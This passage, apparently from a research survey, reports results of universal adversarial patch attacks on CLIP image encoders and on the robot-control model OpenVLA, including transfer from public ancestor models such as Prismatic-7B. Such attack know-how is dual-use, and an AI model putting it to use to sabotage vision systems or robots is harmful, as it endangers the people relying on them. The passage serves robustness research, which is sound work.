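| EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 48.0 | 27.7 |
| Meta-CLIP ViT-L/14 | 34.3 | 20.7 |

OpenAI's and Meta's models have the same design and size, but the patch succeeded almost three times as often on OpenAI's, so robustness in this test depends on more than architecture. Hu and colleagues describe the same patch as working on both the OpenAI and EVA models. If they optimised it on the OpenAI model alone, the lower rates on the others show how well it transfers. The infrared images in this test were synthetic, made from ordinary COCO photographs, so the rates may differ for a real thermal camera.

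Universal patches also work against CLIP on ordinary colour photographs. *AdvCLIP* (2023) designed such patches for attackers who do not know what task the model will perform. *Sample-agnostic Adversarial Perturbation for Vision-Language Pre-training Models* (2024) compared a newer method with AdvCLIP on three CLIP models, using the same patches for ImageNet, CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, the newer method's patch disrupted the features of a ViT-B/16 model so much that its classification collapsed.

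Vision-language models add a language model to an image encoder so that they can describe pictures or answer questions. Developers often build new systems on a public vision-language model, so attackers can use the public model as a substitute for the new system. *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (2026) tested this approach on OpenVLA, which controls a robot from camera images and written instructions. Without an attack, OpenVLA completed 68.75% of its tasks on average.

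Patches made on Prismatic-7B, the model OpenVLA was developed from, reduced this to between 33.2% and 41.4%, depending on the attack's objective. Patches made on LLaVA-1.5, which shares OpenVLA's language model but has a different image encoder, reduced it to between 43.8% and 44.9%. Patches made on PaliGemma-3B, which shares neither component according to the study, had little more effect than random patches. Three source models are too few to separate the effect of each component, but the results suggest that an attacker gains a lot from knowing which public model a system was built on.
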